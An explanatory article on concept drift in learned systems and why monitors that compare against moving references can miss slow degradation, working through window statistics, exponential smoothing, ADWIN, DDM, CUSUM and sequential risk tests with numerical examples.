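# Gradual drift and baseline normalisation: why monitoring for sudden failure can miss slow degradation in learned systems

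## What drift, references and monitoring are

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Spam filters, credit-scoring models, medical risk calculators and chatbots are all learned systems. Developers train the system on past examples and then run it on later cases, which works only as long as the later cases resemble the earlier ones in the ways that matter. Often they stop doing so, so operators monitor the system by comparing its present behaviour, or the data it now receives, with a *reference*, meaning the data, score or model version that stands for normal. If the reference is itself updated from recent behaviour, a slow enough decline can enter it bit by bit (*absorption*) until a worsened state passes for normal (*baseline normalisation*), which happens to people as well as to programs.

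### Changes in the inputs and changes in the answers

For an input X with correct output y, p(X) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and p(y|X) describes the correct output for a given input. Either can change over time. *Concept drift* is a change in the joint distribution p(X, y), which is the product of these two, so at least one of them must have changed.

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference between virtual and real drift with a reader who is looking for an apartment and wants a program to pick out relevant property news. Articles on dwelling houses are relevant, but articles on holiday homes are not. If a new editor changes the news site's writing style, the inputs change but the right answers stay the same, which is *virtual drift*. If the reader buys a house and starts to plan a holiday, the right answers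 for the same articles are reversed, which is *real drift*.

Virtual drift can be harmful. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) describe a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days. Snow does not change what a car is, but the detector has never seen a car in snow. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls virtual drift "expansionary" when it brings in unfamiliar inputs, as in this example, and "zoom-in" when it only concentrates the stream on a subset of familiar ones.

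The distinction matters because a monitor can detect a change in the inputs from the inputs alone, but it typically needs *labels*, the correct answers, to detect real drift, as Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*. Labels often arrive late. In another example from Barboza and colleagues, a patient becomes resistant to a drug, and the recorded dose may look the same while its effect fades.

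The right response also depends on what changed. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested several policies on artificial streams of 20,000 examples, each with a change halfway through. In a stream where the rule linking inputs to answers changed, accuracy was 0.604 without updates and 0.862 with retraining after each alarm. In a stream where only the inputs shifted, retraining used 2,000 labelled examples and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. That shift was moderate, so the second result should not reassure the owner of the car detector. When windows of data barely overlap, Oda's monitor returns a separate verdict, "incomparable", with advice to collect more data.

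The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. For example, severely ill patients may be both more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover, in data that doesn't record severity. If the mix of patients changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment works as before. Barboza and colleagues call this confounder drift. The terms are also unsettled. Gama and colleagues list several incompatible uses of "virtual drift" alone, and *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) has a large table of competing names.

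### Changes in the world and changes in the model

The changes described so far happen outside the system. Google Cloud notes in its documentation that performance can deteriorate even if the model itself has not changed. The model can also change. Gama and colleagues distinguish *retraining*, in which the operator discards the current model and builds a new one from stored data, from *incremental* updating, in which the current model takes in each new example or batch as it arrives. Where a company rents its model from a supplier, the supplier may also replace it with a new version. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in workshops held by the US standards agency NIST in 2025 named the pace of vendors' releases as an obstacle to monitoring.

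Such changes are meant to improve a model but sometimes make it worse. An update can train the model on wrong labels, or fit it to a temporary coincidence, like the link between treatment and recovery above, instead of to a lasting change. A drop in accuracy on live data looks the same whether the world or the model changed. An operator who has kept the old version and some old cases can distinguish these causes. Running both versions on the same cases isolates the effect of the update, and running one version on old and new cases isolates the effect of the data. Results can also vary by chance. Rao and colleagues note that an AI agent may give different results when a user asks for exactly the same task twice. A careful tester therefore also compares an unchanged system with itself, a *null test*, to measure how much of the variation is due to chance.

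### Fast and slow drift

Drift also differs in speed. Gama and colleagues give the example of a sensor in a chemical plant. If an engineer replaces the sensor with one that has a different calibration, the readings jump, which is *abrupt* drift. If the sensor slowly wears out, the readings pass through many intermediate states, and the drift is *incremental*. In *gradual* drift, the old and new behaviour alternate for a while, as when the house-hunter who turns to holiday homes keeps going back to the old interest. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) explains that the two states themselves stay the same during this transition, and only the chance of seeing one or the other changes.

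Not everyone uses the words this way. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) defines drift as "gradual" if the difference between states stays under some maximum over a set period, and as "incremental" if each step also leads further from the old state and closer to the new one, so the same drift can be both. Treating the two patterns together is more useful for monitoring, so *slow drift* here covers both. Whether drift counts as slow depends on the monitor, which computes its statistics from a *window* of consecutive observations. Drift is slow when it takes much longer than one window and abrupt when it finishes within one. For example, a change that takes three months is slow for a monitor with a one-day window but abrupt for one with a one-year window.

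### The parts of a monitor

Any monitor of this kind has four parts: a quantity that it measures, a reference, a way of comparing the two, and a threshold for raising an alarm. For example, one monitor in Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* takes a numerical input such as a customer's weight, divides the range of values into equal intervals, and calculates the share of the latest values in each. It has already done the same for the reference data. It then calculates a distance score between the two sets of shares and sends an email if the score exceeds the threshold, which is 0.3 unless the user changes it.

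The quantity being monitored determines which drifts the monitor can detect. The most direct choice is the system's error rate, but measuring it requires labels. When labels arrive too late to be useful, operators use substitutes such as the distribution of the inputs or predictions, assuming that a shift there hints at worse performance. But inputs can shift without harm, and performance can worsen without such a shift. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, stress that a model's errors are only loosely connected to drift in the data, so a monitor of errors will miss any drift that doesn't affect them.

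The comparison may be a simple difference, a distance score like the one above, or a statistical test of whether two samples could have come from the same source. *Drift detectors* are algorithms that run this comparison on a stream of data and raise the alarm.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces *false alarms*, which are alarms without a drift, but increases *missed detections*, which are drifts without an alarm. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports that a Bonferroni correction, a standard way of making each test stricter when running many, often cut false alarms to near zero in the detectors tested, but also lowered detection rates and made the detectors less sensitive to small or gradual drift. Waiting for more data improves accuracy but lengthens the *detection delay*, the time from the start of a drift to its alarm. No setting removes the problem altogether. Hinder and colleagues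 point out that the smaller a shift is compared with the ordinary spread of the data, the more data a detector needs to detect it, with no upper limit. Rao and colleagues list how to set baselines and thresholds for deployed AI among the open gaps.

### What a monitor can compare with

Users give the reference less attention than the other three parts, but detecting slow drift depends on it most. There are six common choices of reference.

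- A fixed period, usually the training data or the first weeks of use.
- All past data. The window keeps its starting point and grows. Gama and colleagues describe a detector that sets accuracy over a recent window against accuracy over the whole stream so far. This reference moves, but ever more sluggishly, since each new week is a smaller part of the total.
- The last window, or one a set distance back. In an example from Google Cloud's *Set up model monitoring*, the monitor compares the past 24 hours with the same 24 hours one week earlier.
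- The best past result. The detector DDM remembers the lowest error rate so far, gives a warning when the current rate is about two standard deviations above it, and raises an alarm at three. Between alarms, its reference can only get stricter.
- The previous version. Developers test a new release against the one it replaces, often with a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss that still counts as "no worse". After release, the new version becomes the reference for its successor.
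- An outside standard. In a sample set-up for card fraud in Microsoft's *Monitor the performance of models deployed to production*, the monitor matches predictions with the true outcomes and checks them against set figures: 0.95 for accuracy, and 0.8 for precision, the share of flagged payments that really were fraudulent. The system's own past plays no part.

A *fixed anchor* is a reference that its owner sets once and that the behaviour being judged never updates. A *moving reference* is one that recent data or the latest version regularly replaces. The difference is in the updating, not in where the data came from. For example, one of Google Cloud's monitors takes its baseline from live use, but the baseline is still a fixed anchor because the monitor calculates it only once, when the user sets up the job. A fixed window can also be reset. Each time Oda's monitor raises an alarm, it adopts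 the data from after the drift as its new reference. That kind of replacement is less worrying because the alarm comes first.

Many users never choose a reference themselves. Microsoft's older monitoring tool for its Azure cloud service usually used the training dataset as its baseline. By default, its successor compares new data with data from the system's own recent use, so the reference moves over time. However, Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* recommends training data as the baseline for the inputs, "for more meaningful comparison".

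### How a decline can go unnoticed

Suppose a bank uses a learned system to detect fraudulent card payments. Every Monday, a monitor compares the share of fraud the system caught last week with the share it caught the week before. Fraudsters learn by trial and error which payments slip through, so the system catches slightly less each week. The share always varies a little, so the bank has set the alarm threshold to ignore ordinary variation, and each week's loss is too small to cross it. Two years later, the system misses a large part of the fraud it once caught, but the monitor has not raised an alarm because it compares each week only with the one before. If the same loss had happened overnight, the monitor would have raised an alarm the following Monday. An employee who compared the current figures with those from the launch month would also have seen the loss.

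### Why references move

A permanent reference taken from the launch month, the obvious remedy, can become outdated as conditions change. Gama and colleagues note that most adaptive learning algorithms assume the most recent data are the most informative. This assumption is sensible for many purposes. For example, a shop that sold only clothes at launch may now sell furniture to different customers. A monitor that compares today's orders with the first month's will then raise an alarm every day. The alarms will be correct but useless, and staff who get them daily will stop reading them.

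Seasons cause a similar problem. A reference from July makes every December look like drift. Sources disagree on whether seasonal change counts as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) treats hot summers and cool winters as part of the concept, while Hinder and colleagues count seasonal returns as a type of drift. A fixed reference can work if it is broad enough. *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection*, a guideline from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises operators to collect data from peak and off-peak periods and across the seasons. Covering a yearly cycle takes a year of data, which a new product does not have, whereas a moving reference is ready within days.

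A fixed anchor is not always available. The original training data may be missing, in which case Google Cloud suggests comparing current production data with earlier production data. An outside standard needs a steady supply of labels, which may be slow or expensive to get, or may not exist.

Gama and colleagues also note that recent data can mislead when they are noisy, when old conditions return, and when "slow change lasts longer than the window size". They are writing about the windows that select training data, but a monitor's reference window can have the same mismatch.

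How strong these reasons are also depends on what the monitor measures. There is no right mix of customers, so last month's mix is a fair description of normal. But catching a larger share of fraud is always better, and one bad month does not make another acceptable. The case for a moving reference is therefore much weaker for this measure, though not absent. If fraudulent payments become harder to tell from honest ones, perhaps no system could still reach the launch figure, and an alarm against that figure would then reflect a harder task rather than a worse system.

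## How a moving reference hides slow change

The bank's weekly monitor fails because each week's loss is smaller than the ordinary variation between weeks. A calculation for an invented learned system shows how small a loss must be to go undetected, and for how long. The system makes yes-or-no predictions and gets 5% of them wrong at launch. Its error rate then rises steadily, by 1 percentage point every 10,000 predictions. Labels arrive immediately, and the monitor works with windows of 1,000 predictions.

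### Two windows side by side

Let a be the slope (the average change per observation), s the noise (the standard deviation of a single observation) and w the number of observations in a window. The monitor subtracts the average of the previous w observations from the average of the latest w. Each observation in the newer window comes w places after its counterpart in the older one, so the expected difference between the two averages is a·w.

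Chance separates the averages too. An average of w independent observations has variance s²/w, so the difference between two such averages has variance 2s²/w. The square root of this, s·√(2/w), is the standard error, which is the usual size of a difference that arises by chance. Dividing the expected difference by the standard error gives the strength of the drift in one comparison:

a·w / (s·√(2/w)) = a·w^(3/2) / (s·√2)

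This expression does not include the time since the drift began. If the noise stays the same, the expected difference is no larger at the thousandth check than at the first, however much the system has degraded.

In the example, a is 0.000001 per prediction. For a system that is wrong 5% of the time, s is √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.218. With windows of 1,000, the expected difference is 0.1 percentage points and the standard error is almost 1 point, so the drift is about 0.1 standard errors at every check. If the alarm threshold is 3 standard errors, the probability of an alarm at any one check is about 0.0019, compared with 0.0013 for a system that had not changed. Over 50 checks, the operator can expect 0.09 alarms with the drift and 0.07 without it.

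After 50,000 predictions the error rate has doubled to 10%. If a monitor kept the first 1,000 predictions as a fixed anchor, the expected difference from that anchor would now be 5 points. The standard error has also grown, to about 1.17 points, because errors vary more at a rate of 10% than at 5%. The expected difference is therefore about 4.3 standard errors, and this one comparison has roughly a 90% chance of crossing the threshold. But a fixed anchor is still fairly slow to detect the drift, because the expected difference first reaches 3 standard errors after about 33,000 predictions, when the error rate is already above 8%.

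Comparing adjacent windows of 1,000 predictions would work as well only if the error rate rose by about 3 percentage points per window, about 30 times its actual rate.

### Longer windows and wider gaps

Setting the strength of the drift equal to a threshold of z standard errors and solving for w gives the window length that adjacent windows need:

w = (2z²s²/a²)^(1/3)

At z = 3, the example needs about 9,500 predictions in each window, or nearer 10,000 after allowing for the rise in noise. The expected difference then equals the threshold, so the first full comparison has about a 50% chance of raising an alarm. It comes after about 19,000 predictions, well before the anchor with windows of 1,000 would be expected to reach its threshold. A moving reference with long windows can therefore detect drift sooner than a fixed anchor with short ones. But if the first comparison misses the drift,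 later ones are no more likely to detect it, because the expected difference stays at 0.95 points while the noise grows. The distance from a fixed anchor, by contrast, keeps increasing.

The required window length scales as a^(−2/3), so a drift ten times slower needs windows about 4.6 times longer, or 44,000 predictions each. Detection takes longer, but the error rate has risen by only 0.9 points by the time both windows are full, compared with 1.9 in the original example. A monitor can therefore handle very slow drift if its window is long enough, but nobody knows the slope in advance, and a window that is long enough for one drift is too short for a slower one.

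A very long window can miss a short fault. The review *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that large windows can increase accuracy but may miss rapid drifts, while small ones suit sudden drifts but might not capture gradual changes. Suppose a fault adds 10 points to the error rate for 500 predictions and then disappears. It raises the average error rate over a 1,000-prediction window by 5 points, which is more than 4 standard errors. Over a 9,500-prediction window, it raises the average by about half a point, which is less than 2 standard errors.

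Ten times as much labelled data shortens the required window by only about half. If the error rate rises by 0.1 points a day and the bank gets 100 labelled predictions a day, each window must cover about twenty days. With 1,000 labelled predictions a day, it must still cover nine or ten.

Another option is to keep the windows short and move them apart. If their centres are D observations apart, the expected difference is a·D, while the standard error still depends only on w. Comparing today with the same day last week, as one of Google Cloud's examples does, makes the expected difference seven times as large as comparing today with yesterday, without needing more data per window. If the older window stays at launch, D grows over time and the reference is fixed.

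Public health agencies use a small gap of this kind. *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* (Tokars, Burkom and colleagues, 2009) describes C2, an algorithm that looks for unusual numbers of patients with symptoms such as fever. C2 compares each day's count with the mean of a sliding seven-day baseline and raises an alert if the count is more than 3 standard deviations above that mean. The baseline leaves out the two days just before the day being tested, so that the upswing of an outbreak does not contaminate it. If counts are rising steadily, C2 therefore compares each day with the level six days earlier instead of four.

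Even so, a steady rise can escape C2 altogether, because the baseline absorbs it into both its mean and its standard deviation. Suppose the count rises by exactly b patients every day. Once the rise fills the seven-day baseline, today's count is 6b above the baseline mean, and the baseline's standard deviation is at least 2b. The test statistic is therefore at most 3, and an alert requires more than 3. This holds however steep the rise is, because b cancels. An alert can occur only in the first days of the rise, while the baseline still contains older counts, or later because of a chance jump.

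C2's designers had aims other than detecting slow change. Tokars and colleagues list implicit correction for seasonal trends as one advantage of the short baseline, and they tested the algorithm on artificial one-day increases. In data from US military clinics, one version caught 52.3% of these increases with a seven-day baseline and 62.0% with a 28-day baseline, at the same overall alert rate. The longer baseline gave a more stable standard deviation. But when a steady rise is steep enough to swamp the noise, lengthening the baseline from seven to 28 days lowers the highest value the test statistic can reach from 3 to about 2. A longer baseline can therefore improve the detection of jumps while making a steady rise harder to detect.

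### Running averages

Some monitors store a single running average instead of a window. After each new observation x, the monitor moves the average m a fraction of the way towards it:

new m = (1 − L)·m + L·x

The update weight L lies between 0 and 1. Forecasters call this method exponential smoothing, because the weight of each past observation shrinks by the same factor at every step. Nau (2014) shows in *Forecasting with moving averages* that the data in such an average are 1/L periods old on average, and that its forecasts lag behind a trend by about that much. With L = 0.2, the lag is five periods, the same as for a plain average of the last nine observations.

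Under steady drift, the gap between the data and the running average stops growing. Let g be the expected gap just before an update. The update closes a fraction L of it, and the drift then adds a, so the next gap is (1 − L)·g + a. Starting from zero, the gap widens until each update removes as much as the drift adds, which happens when L·g = a. It therefore settles at

g = a/L

After t steps the system has declined by a·t, limited only by the scale, but the gap is still at most a/L. If the alarm threshold is well above a/L, the gap can exceed it only by chance.

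Suppose the monitor in the example calculates one error rate per batch of 1,000 predictions and updates its average with L = 0.2. The drift is 0.1 points per batch, so the gap settles at 0.5 points. With noise at its launch level, 3 standard errors come to about 2.2 points. Each batch still has about a 1% chance of crossing that threshold through random noise, but this chance is no higher after a hundred batches than after twenty if the threshold is adjusted as the noise changes.

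A smaller update weight makes the drift more visible. With L = 0.02, the gap passes 2.2 points after about 28 batches and would eventually reach 5 points. At L = 0, the average never moves, so it is a fixed reference.

Jensen (2004), in *Forecasting Theory*, explains that a small weight suppresses noise but makes the forecast slow to respond, so practical forecasting needs an intermediate value. Forecasters treat this lag as an error and try to keep it small, but it is the only part of a steady drift that a monitor can detect by comparing new observations with the forecast. Tuning a reference to predict the next observation well can therefore make it less useful for detecting slow decline.

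Nau describes an extension, linear exponential smoothing, that keeps running estimates of both the level and the trend and adds the trend to its forecast. Under steady drift, the forecast catches up with the data and the expected gap between them falls to zero. A monitor that only checks for observations far from the forecast would then treat a constant rate of decline as normal. The estimated trend still shows the decline, so an operator can set an alarm on that instead.

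The table compares four references for the example system. In each case the monitor has seen 50,000 predictions and is testing the next 1,000.

| Reference | Expected difference in error rate | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 predictions just before | 0.1 points | 0.07 |
| Running average, L = 0.2 per batch | 0.5 points | 0.5 |
| All 50,000 earlier predictions | 2.55 points | 2.7 |
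| The first 1,000 predictions | 5 points | 4.3 |

A reference that averages all past data falls by about half as much as performance does. The gap between them grows as the decline continues, so the monitor will eventually raise an alarm. Evidence of decline also builds up when the monitor compares new results with the best so far, or keeps a cumulative sum of small deviations.

### Windows that set their own length

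Since the right window length depends on an unknown slope, an algorithm might choose the length from the data. Bifet and Gavaldà published the best-known method of this kind, ADWIN (adaptive windowing), in 2007. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyse a version that works as follows on observations between 0 and 1:

1. Add the new observation to the window.
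2. Consider every point at which the window can split into an older and a newer part, and calculate the average of each part.
3. If the two averages differ by at least a threshold ε at any split, discard the older part and go back to step 2.
4. If no split reaches the threshold, keep the whole window and wait for the next observation.

For parts of n₁ and n₂ observations, the threshold is

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n₁)) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n₂))

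where δ is a small number that the user chooses, and a smaller δ makes the test stricter. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. The inequality holds for any distribution on a bounded range, so ADWIN does not need to know how noisy the data are.

Testing every split creates many opportunities for a false alarm. Bifet and Gavaldà allowed for this by dividing δ by the window length, and derived bounds on the rates of false alarms and missed detections. Komiyama and colleagues consider the proof of these bounds incomplete because it treats the window length as fixed in advance, although it depends on the data. Their own proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to every window that could occur in a stream of T observations. If δ is 1/T³, the probability of any false cut in an unchanging stream is at most 2/T.

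They also bound ADWIN's tracking error, the distance between the average of its window and the true current level. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total error over T steps grows no faster than √T if the stream doesn't change, and no faster than √(MT) if it has M abrupt changes of any size. If the stream changes by at most b per step, the window is likely to grow to a length of order b^(−2/3), and the typical error per step is of order b^(1/3), so ADWIN follows slower drift more closely.

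The exponent is the same as for adjacent windows, for much the same reason. Under steady drift, the centres of the two parts are always half a window apart, so in a window of n observations the expected difference is a·n/2 at every split. The threshold is lowest for a split in the middle, where it equals 2√(ln(1/δ)/n). Setting the two equal gives

n = (16·ln(1/δ) / a²)^(1/3)

With δ = 0.001, the window in the example grows to about 48,000 predictions before the expected difference reaches the threshold. By then the error rate is 9.8%. With the stricter δ from the proof and a stream of 100,000 predictions, the window would grow to about 82,000. These delays are long partly because the threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds even for the noisiest possible data. A threshold based on the actual noise would cut the window earlier.

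A cut counts as an alarm, so ADWIN does detect this drift, but each cut also discards the data that shows the earlier, lower error rate. The first cut removes the oldest 24,000 predictions, the only ones made while the error rate was below 7.4%. After another 24,000 predictions, ADWIN discards everything from before the error rate reached 9.8%. Each alarm reports a difference of about 2.4 points between the two halves of the window. This is still true at the tenth alarm, when the error rate has risen by more than 26 points since launch. An operator who wants to know the total rise must keep a record of every cut or store the launch figures separately. If each alarm only triggers an automatic update, each higher error rate can become the new baseline despite the alarms.

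None of this is a defect in ADWIN as an estimator, because its task is to estimate the current average and old data can distort that estimate. The same conflict arises when choosing training data. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, consider a learner that trains on the latest r examples while the data change by at most Δ per step. The error from having too few examples is of the order of √(ν/r), where ν measures how flexible the family of models is, and the error from using outdated examples is of the order of r·Δ. The two errors are best balanced when r is of the order of ν^(1/3)·Δ^(−2/3), so the exponent of Δ is again −2/3.

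Earlier methods required a known limit on Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal give an algorithm that doesn't. It starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the sample as long as the latest r examples are similar enough to the latest 2r. When the difference is too large for sampling error to explain, it stops and trains on the latest r. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best trade-off that their bound allows, apart from a tiny logarithmic term. The algorithm is designed to select data recent enough to learn from, and it leaves small drifts in the sample because removing them would lose more accuracy than it gained. A monitor that used this sample as a reference would tolerate the same small drifts.

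### Drifts that no amount of data would reveal

All these delays come from noise. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) examines which drifts a detector can miss even without noise. It considers a detector with unlimited data in every window, which can measure each window's average distribution exactly and raises an alarm at any difference. The paper proves that this detector misses a drift if and only if, for every event (such as "the prediction is wrong"), the event's average probability is the same in both windows of every pair the detector compares.

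With two adjacent sliding windows of length l, drift meets this condition only if it repeats exactly every l. A steady decline does not repeat, so the averages of the two windows always differ by a·l. This difference is small but not zero, and a detector with unlimited data would detect it. The weekly monitor misses the decline only because it has too little statistical power.

The theorem for adjacent windows assumes a stream without beginning or end. In a finite stream, these windows can also miss certain swings that grow over time, but they still don't miss a straight decline.

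Repeating patterns can themselves matter. If a fraud detector works badly every night, a monitor that compares each 24 hours with the previous 24 will never show it. But hiding a repeating pattern is sometimes useful. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where pressure follows the daily and weekly rhythm of demand. Comparing one-day windows picked up weekends, while comparing one-week windows mainly picked up the leak, because the weekly rhythm was the same in both weeks.

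A monitor with a fixed reference window can also miss changes. If it compares the reference with a sliding window of length l, it misses any later pattern that repeats every l predictions and has the same average as the reference. For example, suppose the error rate is a constant 5% during the reference period and then alternates between 2% and 8%, spending 500 predictions at each. Every window of 1,000 predictions then averages 5%, so the monitor reports no change, although the system is much worse half the time. The monitor can still detect a steady decline, because the average error rate keeps moving away from the reference.

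Monitoring against a reference that grows to include all past data misses drift only if the drift ends within the reference's initial period and the metric then stays at that period's average. For example, it would miss an error rate that drifted between 3% and 7% during the first month and then stayed at that month's average.

Hinder and colleagues checked these predictions on artificial streams of 1,000 observations, with a sliding window of 100 and 500 runs for each set-up. The results agreed with the theory in all but one case. The exception was a repeating stream, where the detector missed the drift with both adjacent windows and a fixed reference of 100 observations. It found the drift with a fixed reference of 150, because the reference no longer covered a whole number of cycles.

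A combination of detectors misses only the changes that every detector in it misses. Adjacent windows miss repeating patterns, and a growing reference misses patterns that become constant. A pattern that both repeats and becomes constant must have been constant from the start, so with unlimited data this pair would catch every drift. A second fixed-reference monitor with the same window lengths as the first would catch nothing new. Block-based detectors do not have these blind spots, because they search for any change inside a single window instead of comparing two averages.

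These guarantees depend on two conditions. The windows must slide forward continuously, since a detector that updates only in large chunks can miss a change that comes and goes within one chunk. The comparison must also respond to any difference between the two distributions, and some popular tests do not. For instance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of one variable in two samples, so a monitor that applies it to each input separately will miss a change in the correlation between inputs, whichever reference it uses.

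## Tests against a fixed standard

A monitor that keeps the launch figures can still be slow. In the example, a monitor with a fixed anchor and windows of 1,000 predictions needed about 33,000 predictions before the expected difference reached the monitor's threshold. Each check used only the latest 1,000 results and ignored the slightly bad ones before them. Adding those results up makes detection much faster.

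### Cumulative sums

E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published the *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, in 1954. It is a standard tool of industrial quality control. After each observation x, the chart updates a running total S:

new S = max(0, S + x − target − allowance)

It raises an alarm when S reaches a height h. The target is a fixed value, such as the error rate at launch, and the allowance is a small margin that stops ordinary variation from building up in S.

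In the example, x is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. With a target of 0.05, an allowance of 0.01 and h = 20, each error raises S by 0.94 and each correct prediction lowers it by 0.06, but never below zero. An alarm means that in some stretch of predictions ending with the latest one, the system made at least 20 more errors than a 6% error rate would produce. The stretch can have any length, so nobody has to choose a window length.

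The error rate starts at 5% and passes 6% after 10,000 predictions. S then tends to grow, and without chance variation it would reach the threshold of 20 after about 16,300 predictions, when the error rate is 6.6%. The alarm usually comes sooner. Over the last 6,300 of those predictions, the standard deviation of the error count is about 19, almost as large as the threshold. S also cannot fall below zero, so an earlier run with unusually few errors does not offset a later run with unusually many. A numerical approximation puts the median alarm at about 12,000 predictions, when the error rate is 6.2%. About nine in ten alarms come before 16,300.

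If the error rate stays at 5%, false alarms are about 540,000 predictions apart on average, so the chance of one within 50,000 predictions is 9%. The monitor with adjacent windows had a similar false-alarm rate but hardly ever detected the drift.

The chart can still detect slower drift. If the error rate rose ten times more slowly, the alarm would take longer but would usually come before the rate reached 6%, because S would have more time to cross the threshold by chance.

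All this depends on the target staying fixed. If the operator continually re-estimates it as the average error rate over the latest 4,000 predictions, the target lags by about 2,000 predictions, and the current error rate exceeds it by only 0.2 points. Because the allowance is one point, S tends to fall back to zero however long the decline lasts. At this rate of drift, S can grow steadily only if the target lags by more than 10,000 predictions.

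Any mistake in a fixed target is permanent. An estimate from 1,000 launch predictions has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. If the true launch rate was 5.7% but the sample showed 5%, the chart would raise a false alarm about every 18,000 predictions. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 percentage points takes about 47,500 labelled predictions.

### The lowest error rate so far

DDM, the drift detection method that João Gama and others published in 2004, does not need a figure measured at launch. After i predictions, it calculates the share that were wrong, p, and the standard deviation of that share, s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min, and raises an alarm when p + s reaches p_min + 3·s_min.

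This reference never loosens between alarms, but p averages all results so far, so it rises only half as fast as the current error rate. In the example, ignoring chance variation, p + s is lowest after about 3,600 predictions and the alarm comes after about 22,500, when the error rate is above 7.2%.

An unusually good start can also make the reference too strict. DDM commonly begins testing after 30 predictions, and a system with a 5% error rate has a 21% chance of making no errors in those 30. If it makes none, both stored values are zero, and the next error raises an alarm. Oda found that DDM raised an alarm at its default settings in 80% of runs on streams that had not changed, and that none of the settings tested removed the false alarms.

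After an alarm, DDM starts again with a new minimum. As with ADWIN, a degraded state can then become the baseline unless someone has kept the earlier figures.

### Testing for harm

An owner who is willing to accept a 6% error rate may not want an alarm at 5.5%. The CUSUM chart gives no firm protection against one, since at a steady 5.5% it would raise an alarm about every 40,000 predictions. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that makes the acceptable loss explicit. Its null hypothesis, the claim it holds to until the evidence is strong enough, is that

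risk in use ≤ risk at launch + tolerance

Risk is the expected value of any bounded measure of loss, such as the error rate. The test has three steps:

1. From labelled launch data, calculate an upper bound U on the launch risk. The chance that the true risk is above U is at most δ₁.
2. After each new labelled case or batch, calculate a lower bound L on the risk in use. The chance that L is *ever* above the true risk is at most δ₂.
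3. Raise an alarm if L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

The probability of ever raising an alarm while the loss is still acceptable is then at most δ₁ + δ₂, however long the monitoring goes on. Uncertainty about the launch risk makes the test slower to raise an alarm instead of causing false alarms. In one simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, U was about 2.5 points above the risk measured on 1,000 launch cases, which effectively added 2.5 points to the tolerance.

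The word "ever" in the second step matters because ordinary tests assume a single look at the data. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) gives the example of an operator who tests a stable model every day at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the probability of a year without a false alarm is 0.95³⁶⁵, or less than one in a hundred million. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated a common test on a rolling window after every new observation, and the test raised false alarms on 75% of streams without drift.

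One way to get a guarantee that survives repeated looks is to treat the test as a series of bets. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, start with a wealth of 1 and update it after each observed loss z:

new wealth = wealth × (1 + λ·(z − limit))

The stake λ may depend only on earlier results. With a limit of 0.06 and a stake of 0.2, an error multiplies the wealth by 1.188 and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.988. At an error rate of exactly 6% these factors average 1, so the bettor expects no gain, whatever the stakes. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, by Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939. If the wealth does reach 20, the likely reason is that the error rate has exceeded the limit.

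### When the average covers too much history

For data that keep drifting, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the *running risk*, the average risk over the whole period of use, so that their guarantee still holds. A late decline raises this average slowly. In the example, the average passes 6% only after 20,000 predictions, when the current error rate is 7%. If the system had first made 100,000 predictions at a steady 5%, the average would pass 6% about 56,000 predictions into the decline, at a current error rate of 10.6%. The alarm would come even later, because L lies below the observed average.

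The launch standard has not changed in this case. Old results delay the alarm because the test treats them as evidence about the present. The remedy is to limit how old the results in the test can be, while keeping the standard fixed. CUSUM does this by discarding earlier results whenever S returns to zero. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a more general method that starts a new test at every time point and raises an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. Its guarantee is weaker because it limits how often false alarms occur on average, rather than the chance that one ever occurs.

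Restarting a test can help it detect a change much sooner. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured detection delays on three datasets after a sudden change in the relation between inputs and answers. The test of the running risk took between 475 and 813 cases on average, and the restarted version took between 111 and 193. The two had different kinds of limit on false alarms, so the restarts do not explain the whole gap. The computing time of the restarted version, in its simplest form, also grows with the square of the length of the stream.

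*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) reports a similar contrast on real data. It monitored predictions of early loan repayment from 2016 to 2025, including those of a model frozen in 2015. One measure was the calibration slope, which shows how well predicted differences between loans match the real ones and is ideally 1. For the frozen model, a test that accumulated evidence from a fixed start never reached its threshold, while a rule with restarts signalled a fall in April 2018. By the end of the period, the frozen model's fitted slope was 0.76, compared with 0.91 for a model that was kept up to date.

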